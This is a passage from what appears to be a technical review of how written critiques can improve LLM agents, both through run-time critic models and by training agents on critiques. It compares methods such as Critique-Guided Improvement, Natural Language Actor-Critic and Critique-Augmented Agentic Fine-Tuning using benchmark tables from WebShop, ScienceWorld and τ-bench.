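| Fine-tuned on expert data | Scoring model | 73.97 | 38.26 | 56.00 | 56.08 |
| Fine-tuned on expert data | GPT-4o | 55.65 | 48.48 | 58.00 | 54.04 |
| Fine-tuned on expert data | Trained critic | 74.68 | 55.94 | 56.00 | 62.21 |
| Iterative fine-tuning | None | 78.21 | 41.42 | 55.00 | 58.21 |
| Critique-Guided Improvement | Trained critic | 76.17 | 78.43 | 68.00 | 74.20 |

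Some of the gains reported in the paper's text don't match its tables. In the text, the critic added 42.89 to the untrained actor's average, the scoring model added 5.09, and fine-tuning on expert data added 33.11. In the tables, these gains are 48.79, 10.99 and 39.01. The text's figures all imply a starting score of about 18.55 instead of 12.65, so they may have been calculated from an earlier baseline. The text also labels the gains as percentages, but they are differences in points. The methods rank in the same order with either set of figures.

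The critic added only 10.55 points to the fine-tuned actor's score, compared with 48.79 for the untrained actor. Yang and colleagues infer that fine-tuned models struggle to use critiques. Fine-tuning does seem to have made the actor less responsive to advice on ScienceWorld, where the untrained actor reached 68.51 with the critic and the fine-tuned actor reached only 55.94 with the same critic. A simpler explanation is that the fine-tuned actor had already learned much of the critic's advice from the expert trajectories. That would fit WebShop, where the fine-tuned actor did slightly worse with the critic than without it, but it can't explain the ScienceWorld result.

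To test whether the critique-action pairs fixed this, Yang and colleagues removed them from the first training iteration. The average score with the critic fell from 68.50 to 50.37, with the largest drop, 26.94 points, on ScienceWorld. The pairs clearly matter, but removing them also cut 3,550 training examples and left only 472 newly collected trajectories. The actor trained without the pairs also scored lower than the actor fine-tuned on expert data alone (62.21), even though its training included additional successful trajectories. Either training on more trajectories makes an actor respond less to critiques, or the results vary considerably between training runs.

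Yang and colleagues also measured the *revision ratio*, the share of actions that change after critique. They divided each trajectory into five stages and found that the ratio was highest in the first and dropped sharply afterwards. Between the first and last training iterations, the first-stage ratio rose by 8.02 points on ScienceWorld, 17.81 on WebShop and 9.12 on TextCraft. The critic thus affects early exploration most, although the ratio includes harmful changes as well as useful ones.

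On ScienceWorld, the critic raised the untrained actor's score by 59.64 points on the tasks with the shortest expert solutions, but by 43.95 on those with the longest. Training the actor helped most on the long tasks, adding 28.75 points after three iterations. The actor seems to have to learn separately how to follow advice over many dependent steps.

### How much of the gain is expert knowledge

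The trained critic beat GPT-4o by 29.16 points, even though it is a much smaller model that learned by imitating GPT-4o's critiques. Its advantage must come from the training, because GPT-4o had the expert solutions when it wrote the training critiques but not when it wrote critiques during the test.

Expert data can also be used to train the actor directly. Compared with using the untrained actor alone, Yang and colleagues gained 39.01 points by training the actor on expert data, 48.79 by training the critic on it, and 49.56 by training both. Training both added little more than training the critic alone, which suggests that the two methods provide much of the same knowledge.

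The critic still has some advantage over direct training on ScienceWorld and TextCraft. It comments on the actor's own mistakes, which an expert trajectory doesn't contain, and it had about 32,000 examples to learn from. Yang and colleagues didn't train a second critic on critiques that GPT-4o wrote without the expert solutions, a comparison that would show how much the solutions contribute. Zeng and colleagues later made that comparison for critiques used to train the actor.

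In the ScienceWorld experiments, the training and evaluation tasks may overlap. Yang and colleagues write that they sampled 350 training simulations "from the ScienceWorld test set", and they report results on 200 ScienceWorld test tasks without stating that the two samples are separate. Elsewhere they describe the test set as unseen, so the phrase may be a slip. If the samples do overlap, the critic may have learned from expert solutions to some of the evaluation tasks. The other methods trained on those tasks would benefit too, though not necessarily as much.

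ScienceWorld is also where the method has its largest lead. Averaged over WebShop and TextCraft alone, the results are much closer:

| Method | Average without ScienceWorld |
|---|---|
| Untrained actor with trained critic | 57.9 |
| Fine-tuned actor alone | 61.1 |
| Fine-tuned actor with scoring model | 65.0 |
| Fine-tuned actor with trained critic | 65.3 |
| Iterative fine-tuning | 66.6 |
| Critique-Guided Improvement | 72.1 |

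The full method's lead over iterative fine-tuning shrinks from 16.0 points to 5.5. The remaining lead comes entirely from TextCraft, where a 13-point difference on 100 tasks is only about two standard errors. With the fine-tuned actor, scores and written critiques now perform almost equally well, which weakens the paper's claim that verbal feedback is more effective than numbers. The full method also needs extra generations from the critic at every step, whereas iterative fine-tuning uses only the actor.

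### Critics trained on the outcome

A critic can learn without expert solutions if the training rewards critiques that lead to success. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach for programs, with a critic that learned to maximise the corrections made by a fixed code-writing model. Polezhaev and colleagues adapted the idea to agents in the middle of a task:

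1. The actor, whose weights never change, begins a task and stops at a randomly chosen step.
2. The critic writes 16 different critiques of the attempt so far.
3. For each critique, the actor continues from the same state to the end of the task.
4. A critique earns 1 if its continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the better critiques in the group more likely.

Each critique's *advantage* determines how strongly the training favours or discourages it. If Rᵢ is the reward of critique *i*, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards, then:

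advantageᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) ÷ σ

Suppose four of the 16 continuations succeed. Then μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so the successful critiques each have an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the rewards are identical and can't be used to rank the critiques, so training discards the group. A single continuation is a noisy measure of a critique, because the actor may succeed despite bad advice, but using five continuations per critique gave similar final results and took more computation.

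The method needs a way to tell whether the task succeeded and an environment that can return to the same state 16 times, but it doesn't need expert trajectories or model critiques. The trained critic roughly doubled Qwen3-4B's success on ALFWorld and on MuSiQue with supplied passages. It also helped larger actors it had never been paired with. With Wikipedia search, however, larger actors gained only 0.81 to 6.19 points, and the smallest of these gains are well within the margin of error.

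Training the actor directly was about as effective as training a critic. Applying the same kind of reinforcement learning to Qwen3-4B itself gave 49.69% on MuSiQue with supplied passages, compared with 46.88% for the untrained actor with the trained critic. With Wikipedia search, training the actor gave 19.69% and using the trained critic gave 21.13%. A separate critic is therefore most attractive when developers can't change the actor's weights or want to use one critic with several actors.

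### Fitting the advice to the actor

Polezhaev and colleagues use a looser format than Yang and colleagues. Their critic writes an analysis of the attempt so far and advice for the next steps, but its prompt forbids it to give commands or a full sequence of actions. The restriction matters because the critic's reward depends only on success. If the critic could solve a task in one go, such as a mathematics problem, it could earn the reward by writing out the solution for the actor to copy. It would then learn to solve such problems rather than to advise, and would probably be less useful for other actors and tasks.

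The most useful advice also differed between actors. On DeepDive, a set of questions that require web search, Qwen3-4B tended to stop before it had enough evidence and benefited most from suggestions about what to search for. Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching after it had found the answer and benefited most from advice to stop and answer. These are correlations, because the actors chose when to ask for help and the critic chose its advice to suit the situation. They suggest that a fixed instruction such as "look for more evidence" could help one actor and distract another.

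An actor's weaknesses also change as it learns, so a critic can go out of date. Polezhaev and colleagues trained an actor on MuSiQue until its success rate stopped improving, at 49.69%, and then paired it with each of two critics. The older critic, trained with the original actor, raised success to 51.69%, while the newer one, trained with the improved actor, raised it to 63.56%. The newer critic had no such advantage with Wikipedia search, which neither it nor the improved actor had trained on. Success there was 23.38% with the newer critic and 24.44% with the older one, which had trained on Wikipedia search.

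Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, therefore update the critic and the actor together. Their critic reads a complete attempt and its score, *s*, and writes eight critiques. The actor tries the task again with each, and the critic's reward depends on the new score, *s′*:

reward = ln[(1 − s + 0.1) ÷ (1 − s′ + 0.1)]

The formula gives a larger reward for improvements near the top of the scale. A rise from 0.10 to 0.15 earns about 0.05, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.29. This encourages the critic to look for small remaining faults in attempts that are nearly right. When the reward was the plain difference in scores instead, Qwen3-4B's results fell from 90.03 to 86.69 on WebShop and from 82.88 to 78.55 on ScienceWorld.

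When Li and colleagues froze the critic and kept training the actor, the ScienceWorld score fell further, to 68.58. Reinforcement learning without a critic reached 79.14, so critiques from a poorly matched critic were worse than none. On WebShop, however, the actor with a frozen critic scored slightly higher than plain reinforcement learning, at 83.60 against 82.37. The experiment probably overstates the effect of outdated critiques, because the critic starts as the same general model as the actor, and freezing it from the outset also leaves it untrained. Critique-Guided Improvement also keeps its critic fixed while the actor changes over three training iterations, but that critic had learned the tasks beforehand.

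## Training an agent on critiques so that it needs no critic when it runs

A critic that works alongside an agent adds model calls to every task. If the agent learns from critiques during training instead, developers generate them only once, and the agent then works in a single pass, with no critic or revision rounds. Training can also use feedback that is unavailable when the agent runs, such as critiques by a model given the correct solution.

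Training a model to revise its answers using critiques doesn't by itself teach it to answer well without them. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained models that answer a problem, read a critique and answer again. When ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded both answers, the second improved but the first hardly did. To improve the first answer, they tried training the model either to give the revised answer directly from the original problem or to predict the critique. Both methods worked better than *GRPO*, a common reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The tasks were puzzles, mathematics and creative writing, and none involved acting in an environment.

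For the first method, Song and colleagues compare revised answers with the average first answer rather than with one another. If critiques make 95% of revised answers correct, all the answers in a group of eight will be correct about 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and comparing them with one another would then teach the model nothing. Comparing them with the average first answer lets the model keep learning until its first answers are right too.

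Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning trains an agent to critique its own mistakes, and Natural Language Actor-Critic trains an agent to produce revised actions directly. Critique-Guided Improvement also trains its agent partly on critiques, but still uses a critic when the agent runs.

### How Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning works

Zeng and colleagues call the model they train the *student* and the model that reviews its work the *expert*.

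1. The student attempts each training task 16 times, without a critic.
2. The expert labels every turn correct or incorrect. It can see information that the student can't, such as the reference solution and the scoring criteria.
3. For each incorrect turn, the expert writes a critique and the action the student should have taken.
4. The researchers turn each labelled turn into a training example. After a mistake, the wrong action stays in the context, followed by a fixed message, the *interjection*, which tells the student that the action was wrong and asks for an explanation and a correct action.
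5. They fine-tune the student to write the expert's critique and then the corrected action. On correct turns, it learns to repeat what it did.

If *q* is the context, *y* the text the student learns to write, ρ the interjection and *a′* the corrected action, then:

correct turn: q = h, y = a

incorrect turn: q = h + a + ρ, y = c + a′

L(θ) = −Σ w log π_θ(y | q)

The plus signs in the first two lines join pieces of text. The weight *w* is 1 for incorrect turns and 0.1 for correct ones. Raising the weight for correct turns to 0.5 lowered success by 7.2 and 5.6 points in tests on two students, probably because the student then spent most of its training copying its own output. Leaving out the correct turns lowered one student's success by 7.1 points.

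In the banana-chip task, the context would contain the request, the search results, the click on the strawberry banana crisps and the interjection. The student would learn to write something like "I chose strawberry banana, but the request is for apple cinnamon" (an invented example) and then click on the freeze-dried banana crisps. The expert writes in the first person, so the student can be trained to produce the same text unchanged. On WebShop, the expert is also prompted to justify each critique from what is on the screen and never to mention the target product.

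After training, the agent runs without the interjection or the expert. For WebShop, the expert had to judge every turn of 1,600 attempts. A critic that reviewed every action at run time would make about as many calls over 1,600 tasks of similar length. An agent that handles many more tasks than that can therefore save more compute than its training used, although training also includes generating the attempts and fine-tuning the agent.

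### What the critique text adds

Zeng and colleagues compared four kinds of training example for the turns that the expert marked as wrong:

| Training method | What the student sees | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Action distillation | History | Corrected action |
| Correction only | History, mistake, interjection | Corrected action |
| Critique only | History, mistake, interjection | Critique |
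| Full method | History, mistake, interjection | Critique, then corrected action |

They tested the students on 100 WebShop requests and on 60 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark τ³-bench. Each student attempted every task 16 times. The expert was always Gemma 4 31B. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Benchmark and student | Untrained | Full method | Action distillation | Correction only | Critique only |
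|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 46.6 | 35.9 | 37.0 | 42.6 |
| τ²-bench, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 52.1 | 49.7 | 49.3 | 53.2 |
| τ²-bench, Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 69.4 |
| τ²-bench, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 60.3 | 52.1 | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 65.3 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 60.3 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 62.6 | 59.2 | 58.0 | 59.5 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 57.9 | 60.4 |
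| WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 58.9 | 31.6 | 37.1 | 54.8 |

The full method beat action distillation in all eight cases, by 8.4 points on average. Keeping the mistake in the context accounts for only 1.3 of those points, which is the average lead of correction-only training over action distillation. Adding the critique accounts for the other 7.1. Training on critiques alone also beat training on corrections alone in every case, by 5.0 points on average. Without Nemotron's results on WebShop, the two leads fall to 5.6 and 3.1 points.

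This design isolates the effect of the critique, which run-time comparisons can't do. A critic that works during a task changes the agent's later steps and adds computation, so either could explain a higher score. Here, every version of a student learns from the same attempts and annotations and runs without a critic. Correction-only training and the full method differ only in the critique text and the matching request for an explanation in the prompts.

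The comparison still doesn't show which property of the text matters. Critiques make the training targets longer, and none of the four methods pairs mistakes with irrelevant critiques to test the effect of length. A critique can also imply the correction. One of the expert's model critiques, "I clicked Buy Now before selecting the requested color", makes the right action fairly obvious.

### Why learning to explain can change actions

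It isn't obvious why practice at explaining mistakes should help an agent that won't have to explain them later. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, tested this effect without an expert. Their agent, Qwen3.5-4B, tried to fix software problems, received the available feedback and wrote an explanation of each attempt. They then fine-tuned it only on these explanations. The training loss included no actions or rewards, and the agent couldn't read the explanations in later attempts.

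After 20 updates, the success rate of the agent trained on critiques had risen from 44.2% to 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. GRPO reached 48.0% after 40 updates, a difference of only six tasks. GRPO can't learn from a group of attempts that all fail. The agent trained on critiques began to solve two tasks it had failed in all 64 attempts, though after 40 updates it solved them only 1.75% and 3.29% of the time.

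Light and colleagues also checked which recorded turns became more likely after ten updates. Training on explanations made 32.4% of correct turns more likely, but 21.2% of incorrect ones. With GRPO, the shares were 44.1% and 45.3%. An explanation seems to help the model distinguish the good steps in an attempt from the bad ones, whereas a single reward at the end applies to all of them. GPT-6 Astra labelled the turns as correct or incorrect, so the result depends on the accuracy of its labels.

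The content of the explanations also affected the agent's behaviour. Prompting for explanations of how the agent could have solved a task more directly led to later attempts that took 13.1% fewer turns, even though training included no penalty for length.

### What the expert has to know

Zeng and colleagues tested how much the expert's privileged information contributes by having the expert annotate the same τ²-bench attempts again, with or without that information, and with detailed or minimal instructions about what counts as a mistake.

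| Expert's instructions | Privileged information | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Yes | 46.6% | 52.1% | 60.3% |
| Detailed | No | 34.2% | 44.7% | 57.7% |
| Minimal | Yes | 40.1% | 50.0% | 60.7% |
| Minimal | No | 32.9% | 43.3% | 57.2% |

With detailed instructions, removing the privileged information lowered success by 7.5 points on average, about half of the method's gain over the untrained students. Simplifying the instructions while keeping the information lowered success by only 2.7 points. It therefore makes sense for developers who have reference solutions for their training tasks to give them to the expert before spending much time on its prompt.

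The 7.5 points reflect more than the quality of the critique text, because an expert without the reference solution may also mark different turns as wrong and propose different corrections. For the two Gemma students, critiques from this less informed expert gave worse results than action distillation with a fully informed one (34.2% against 35.9%, and 44.7% against 49.7%). Nemotron did better with the critiques, at 57.7% against 52.1%.

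Privileged information also explains how a model can learn from critiques of its own work. When Gemma 4 31B was both student and expert, its success rose by 4.3 points on τ²-bench and 7.9 on WebShop. As the expert, it could see reference actions or the target product, so it didn't rely on its own judgement alone. Zeng and colleagues didn't test this model without the extra information. Training on critiques also beat action distillation by only 2.7 points on τ²-bench and 1.4 on WebShop.

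### Imitating the expert's own attempts

A simpler way to use an expert is to let it do the tasks and train the student on its trajectories, which is called *expert-trajectory distillation*. On τ²-bench, the two smaller Gemma students did slightly better with this method than with critiques, reaching 50.4% and 53.8%, but Nemotron did 7 points worse, reaching 53.3%.

On WebShop, training without critiques lowered the students' success rates to between 15.0% and 19.1%, well below their rates before training. They typically kept searching until they ran out of turns, without buying anything. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the students had learned how the expert explores but not when it stops. When trained with critiques, the same three students reached 58.9% to 65.3%, more than the expert's 53.1% without privileged information.

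Fine-tuning on expert data greatly improved Yang and colleagues' actor on WebShop, so imitation doesn't always lead to such a collapse. Critiques still plausibly have an advantage when a student's mistakes differ from the expert's, because they cover situations the expert would never have entered.

Combining the two methods can also help some models. On τ²-bench, training on an equal mixture of expert trajectories and critique examples raised the smaller Gemma students to 53.7% and 60.1%, higher than with either source alone, but lowered Nemotron from 60.3% to 56.0%.

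Training on critiques may also prepare a student better for reinforcement learning. After 300 steps of GRPO on τ²-bench, Nemotron scored about 5 points higher on unseen tasks if it had first been trained on critiques than if it had first been trained on expert trajectories or gone straight to GRPO. Training on expert trajectories first led to higher rewards during GRPO than going straight to it, but not to higher scores on unseen tasks. Zeng and colleagues tested this with only one student.

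### A second training iteration

A trained student makes different mistakes, so new attempts and new critiques might teach it more. Zeng and colleagues repeated the whole procedure once:

| Student | τ²-bench, first iteration | τ²-bench, second | WebShop, first iteration | WebShop, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 46.6% | 48.2% | 65.3% | 72.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 52.1% | 55.2% | 62.6% | 64.9% |
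| Gemma 4 31B | 69.4% | 65.4% | 61.0% | 62.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 60.3% | 58.8% | 58.9% | 69.8% |

The second iteration of training improved every student on WebShop, by 5.3 points on average. On τ²-bench, it helped two students and harmed two. Gemma 4 31B, which learned from its own critiques, fell back to within 0.3 points of its untrained success rate there. Developers should therefore test each new version on held-out tasks and keep the previous one.

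### Whether the trained agent still benefits from a critic

Zeng and colleagues tested whether training had transferred everything the critic knew by letting the expert, with its privileged information, replace any action it considered wrong at run time. On τ²-bench, Gemma 4 E2B needed 3.20 corrections per attempt after critique training, down from 4.19 before, so it had learned to avoid some mistakes. The expert still knew much that the trained model didn't, since its corrections raised the model's success rate from 46.6% to 70.3%. That increase overstates what an ordinary critic could add, because no deployed critic would have the reference solution.

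On WebShop, the trained students also needed fewer corrections, but with the expert's help they succeeded less often than the untrained students. For Gemma 4 E4B, success with corrections fell from 80.0% to 68.0%. The expert may have tended to miss the mistakes that remained after training.

*CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a trained agent with and without a critic that has no privileged information. The critic checks each proposed action for invented facts, broken company rules and misuse of tools. The agent trains on successful attempts made with this critic. The critiques stay in the history, but the agent learns to predict only the actions. The table shows results on 114 retail tasks from τ-bench, the first version of the customer-service benchmark. *Pass^k* is the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, whereas pass@k requires only one success.

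| Agent | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on successful attempts | 27.6% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, CAST without critic | 26.1% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, CAST with critic | 28.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on successful attempts | 27.6% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, CAST without critic | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, CAST with critic | 29.8% | 13.0% |

On these tasks, the critic made little difference to single attempts and lowered reliability over four attempts. However, the agents had trained only on retail tasks, and the critic was sometimes more useful in other domains. On airline tasks, it raised the larger agent's pass^1 from 9.5% to 20.5% and the smaller agent's from 19.0% to 27.5%. The smaller model had scored 32.5% before any training, so the critic made up only part of the drop caused by training on retail tasks. On telehealth tasks, the critic lowered both agents' scores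 by about 5 points, but that test had only 20 tasks.

### How Natural Language Actor-Critic works

An expert with the right answers isn't always available. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, Hong and colleagues train a critic to predict in words what will follow from an action, then train the agent on the actions it produces when given the critic's advice. They use the same model for every role, with different prompts.

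The method adapts a standard idea from reinforcement learning. A *value function*, Q, predicts the total future reward after an action. It can learn from one step at a time through the *Bellman backup*, which sets the target for the current prediction to the reward just received plus the prediction for the next step:

target for Q(hₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + E[Q(hₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)]

Here *t* is the step number and *r* the reward. In the language version, a *language successor model*, M, replaces the number with a short description, *d*, of how the rest of the attempt will probably go and whether it will succeed. The *language Bellman backup* then works as follows:

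1. Before seeing the result of action aₜ, the model describes the likely future, dₜ.
2. The environment returns the real next observation.
3. From there, the model describes the remaining future, dₜ₊₁.
4. The model merges the observation and dₜ₊₁ into a new description, with more emphasis on the observation.
5. Training makes M more likely to write this better-informed description in step 1.

If B is the merging operation, the backup gives each possible description this probability:

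(backup of M)(dₜ | hₜ, aₜ) = Pr[dₜ = B(rₜ, hₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁, dₜ₊₁)]

The next history and action come from the environment and the agent, and dₜ₊₁ comes from M. The critic's loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far M's descriptions are from these targets:

L_critic = KL(backup of M ‖ M)

Because the backup needs only one real step, training can reuse steps from old attempts. A slowly changing copy of the model generates the targets, which helps keep training stable.

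An *evaluator* prompt next turns *k* predicted futures into a critique. A *refinement policy*, π_r, which is the same model with an instruction to revise, can then improve the action over *m* rounds:

a′ₜ ~ π_r(· | hₜ, aₜ¹, cₜ¹, …, aₜᵐ, cₜᵐ)

The superscripts number the proposals and their critiques. Finally, the agent learns to produce the revised action from the history alone:

L_agent = −log π_θ(a′ₜ | hₜ)

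This last step lets the agent run without a critic. Hong and colleagues found that one predicted future (k = 1) and one round of revision (m = 1) were enough, though they note that less predictable environments may need more futures.

In one τ-bench task, a customer wants to exchange a couple of items. The agent is about to change the order for the first item, but the shop's rules allow only one such change. The critic predicts that this change will succeed but the next one will fail. The agent then revises its action and first asks the customer whether anything else needs changing. A critic that judged only the immediate result would have approved the original action.

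### Results and limits of Natural Language Actor-Critic

Hong and colleagues trained two models on 2,500 retail scenarios from τ-bench and tested them on 500 new retail scenarios and 500 airline scenarios. They compared the method with GRPO and with *PPO*, a reinforcement-learning method that learns a numerical value function. The table shows success rates averaged over three training runs. In "Choosing by critique", the agent learns from the best-rated of several sampled actions and doesn't revise them.

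| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B, retail | Qwen2.5-7B, airline | QwQ-32B, retail | QwQ-32B, airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| GRPO | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Choosing by critique | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Natural Language Actor-Critic | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

The smaller model clearly improved, but the larger model's lead over PPO was only 0.04 on retail tasks and 0.02 on airline tasks, which is weak evidence on 500 scenarios. All methods had the same number of training updates, but Natural Language Actor-Critic may have used more computation because it also has to generate predictions, critiques and revisions. A version that took half of each training batch from old attempts scored 0.39 and 0.58 on retail tasks, so it achieved similar results with half as many new samples.

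The trained critic seems to predict success less accurately than a numerical critic trained on the same attempts. Hong and colleagues had another model convert each critique into a probability of success, then measured *explained variance*, the share of variation in outcomes that the predictions account for. On 100 retail attempts, training raised the critic's score from 0.18 to 0.33, but the numerical critic scored 0.41. However, the numerical critic was trained for exactly this measure, and converting text into a number may lose information. Critiques worked much better for revising actions than for choosing among them, scoring 0.42 against 0.29 with the smaller model on retail tasks. This supports the view that a written critique is most useful for suggesting an action the agent hasn't proposed.

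The paper also proves that, at convergence, the critiques rank actions in the same order as the true value function. The proof needs strong assumptions:

- The reward is a linear function of some features of the agent's state.
- Merging two descriptions in words corresponds to adding their internal representations, with less weight on the future.

A further result, that training reaches the best possible policy, also requires that critiques always rank actions consistently and that the refinement policy never makes an action worse. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are hard to ensure in practice. There is good reason to doubt the second, given evidence that models turn correct answers into wrong ones when they revise them.

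During long training, the model gradually lost the ability to follow the prompts for predicting and revising, and its training score eventually collapsed to zero in every run. Hong and colleagues stopped training before this became noticeable. Penalties for drifting from the original model prevented the collapse but did little to improve the final results. Training the refinement policy directly brought only marginal gains and took far more resources.

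### Replaying failures to make revision work better

Training on past mistakes can also help an agent that will keep revising at run time. *REVES* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lets a model revise its answer up to eight times and keeps the sequences that start with a wrong answer and end with a correct one. Each wrong answer in these sequences becomes a separate exercise in which the model sees the problem, the failed answer and a notice that it is incorrect, and reinforcement learning rewards a correct revision. In other exercises, the model judges whether an answer is correct. The method needs a reliable way to check answers during training, and Liu and colleagues tested it on mathematics, code and puzzles, not in agent environments.

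On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 18.9% with a single answer after training on revision sequences split into separate exercises, compared with 18.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 19.4% after training on whole sequences. With up to 32 answers and feedback from public tests, it solved 29.5% after training on the separate exercises, 23.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 25.5% after training on whole sequences. Almost all of the benefit therefore depends on revision at run time. Three training iterations on the separate exercises took about 30 hours, while the equivalent training on whole sequences took more than 48.

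Liu and colleagues generate new exercises in every training iteration. Generating them only once gave substantially worse results, because the model soon stopped making the mistakes in those exercises. The exercises contain no written explanation of the error, so the gain shows the value of practising revision, not of critique text.

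## Deciding when to ask for a critique

A critic can rescue an agent's failing attempt, but it can also spoil one that was going well. Developers have to decide whether a critic should intervene on a given kind of task and, if so, at which steps. Vasudev and colleagues address the first question with a short calculation that needs only the outcomes of the same tasks run with and without the critic.

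### Counting recoveries and disruptions

Each task has one of four outcomes. The counts below come from one run of Qwen-3-8B on 100 HotPotQA questions:

| | Fails with critic | Succeeds with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without critic | 35 | 7 (recoveries) |
| Succeeds without critic | 11 (disruptions) | 47 |

The *failure rate*, *p*, is the share of tasks that the agent fails without the critic, here 0.42. The *recovery rate*, *r*, is the share of those failures that succeed with the critic: 7 ÷ 42, or 0.17. The *disruption rate*, *d*, is the share of the original successes that fail with it: 11 ÷ 58, or 0.19. Recoveries make up p·r of all tasks and disruptions make up (1 − p)·d, so:

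change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d

In this run, the change is 0.07 − 0.11, a loss of four points. The critic helps only if p·r is larger than (1 − p)·d, which means that the failure rate has to exceed a threshold:

p* = d ÷ (r + d)

The threshold here is 0.53, well above the agent's failure rate of 0.42. The more often an agent succeeds by itself, the more successes a critic can turn into failures. The formula compares one way of using a critic with not using it, and each further round of revision could again undo solved tasks.

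### An accurate critic that lowers success

Vasudev and colleagues fine-tuned a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to predict from an unfinished attempt whether it would fail. The critic's *AUROC* was 0.94, which means that it gave a step from a failed attempt a higher probability of failure than a step from a successful one 94% of the time. When the probability exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the latest action and let the agent retry, or let the action stand and added a warning. It could do this up to three times per attempt. The researchers tested both responses with raw and with recalibrated probabilities, which gives four versions:

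| Benchmark | Agent | Success without critic | Success with critic (four versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
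| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

Even the best version lowered MiniMax-M2.1's HotPotQA score by about 26 points. The largest gain anywhere was 2.8 points, on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed.

All the disruptions affected attempts that would have succeeded within the first two steps. Asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, Qwen-3-8B immediately gave the correct answer, "Gweilo". After three interventions, it answered in Chinese characters instead of the English spelling the question required. The share of HotPotQA questions that MiniMax-M2.1 left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. Vasudev and colleagues therefore advise against intervening in the first two steps, which recovers two or three points. But waiting longer can lower success. On ALFWorld, allowing the system to undo only late actions reduced Qwen-3-8B's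 success to 4.3%, below its result without a critic.

Better predictions would not have helped much. With Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, the success rate was 51.0% with the critic's interventions and 49.0% with the same number of interventions at random steps. Vasudev and colleagues also calculated that intervening only in attempts that were going to fail would raise success on HotPotQA by 4.0 to 7.7 points, whereas always choosing the better of two complete attempts would raise it by 6.7 to 11.0 points.

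### Trying the critic on 50 tasks

Before deploying a critic, developers can run about 50 tasks with and without it and estimate *p*, *r* and *d*. Vasudev and colleagues recommend going ahead only if the failure rate exceeds the threshold by a safety margin. Their pilot with Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld gave p = 0.89, r = 0.12 and d = 0.56, so:

p* = 0.56 ÷ (0.12 + 0.56) = 0.82

change in success = 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045

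The pilot can't test the formula, because *r* and *d* came from the pilot's own results, so the predicted gain of about 4.5 points should be close to the measured 4.7. The full run of 202 tasks can. Qwen-3-8B failed on 94.2% of those tasks without the critic, and at that failure rate the pilot's *r* and *d* predict a gain of about 8 points. The actual gain was between 1.1 and 2.8 points, so the pilot predicted the direction correctly but overestimated the size.

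The disruption rate is estimated from only about five successes in each run of 50 tasks. If the true rate were up to 0.2 higher or lower, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.86.

Luck also affects both rates. If an agent has a 30% chance of success on every task and the critic has no effect, a second run would on average still "recover" 30% of the failures and "disrupt" 70% of the successes. These changes cancel out in the total, but neither rate measures the critic's effect, and both would change with the agent's success rate. Running the pilot tasks a second time without the critic would show how many of the changes happen anyway.

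The paper's own counts should also be treated with caution. It reports 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM-4.7 on HotPotQA and GAIA combined, which would mean a clear gain, yet no version of the critic raised the model's success rate on either benchmark. A 50-task pilot is still worth running because it would probably reveal a 26-point loss, but it is too small to distinguish a three-point gain from no gain.

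### Whether detailed critiques are safer

The critic in these experiments gives only a single number as feedback, so the results may not apply to critiques that explain a mistake and suggest a fix.

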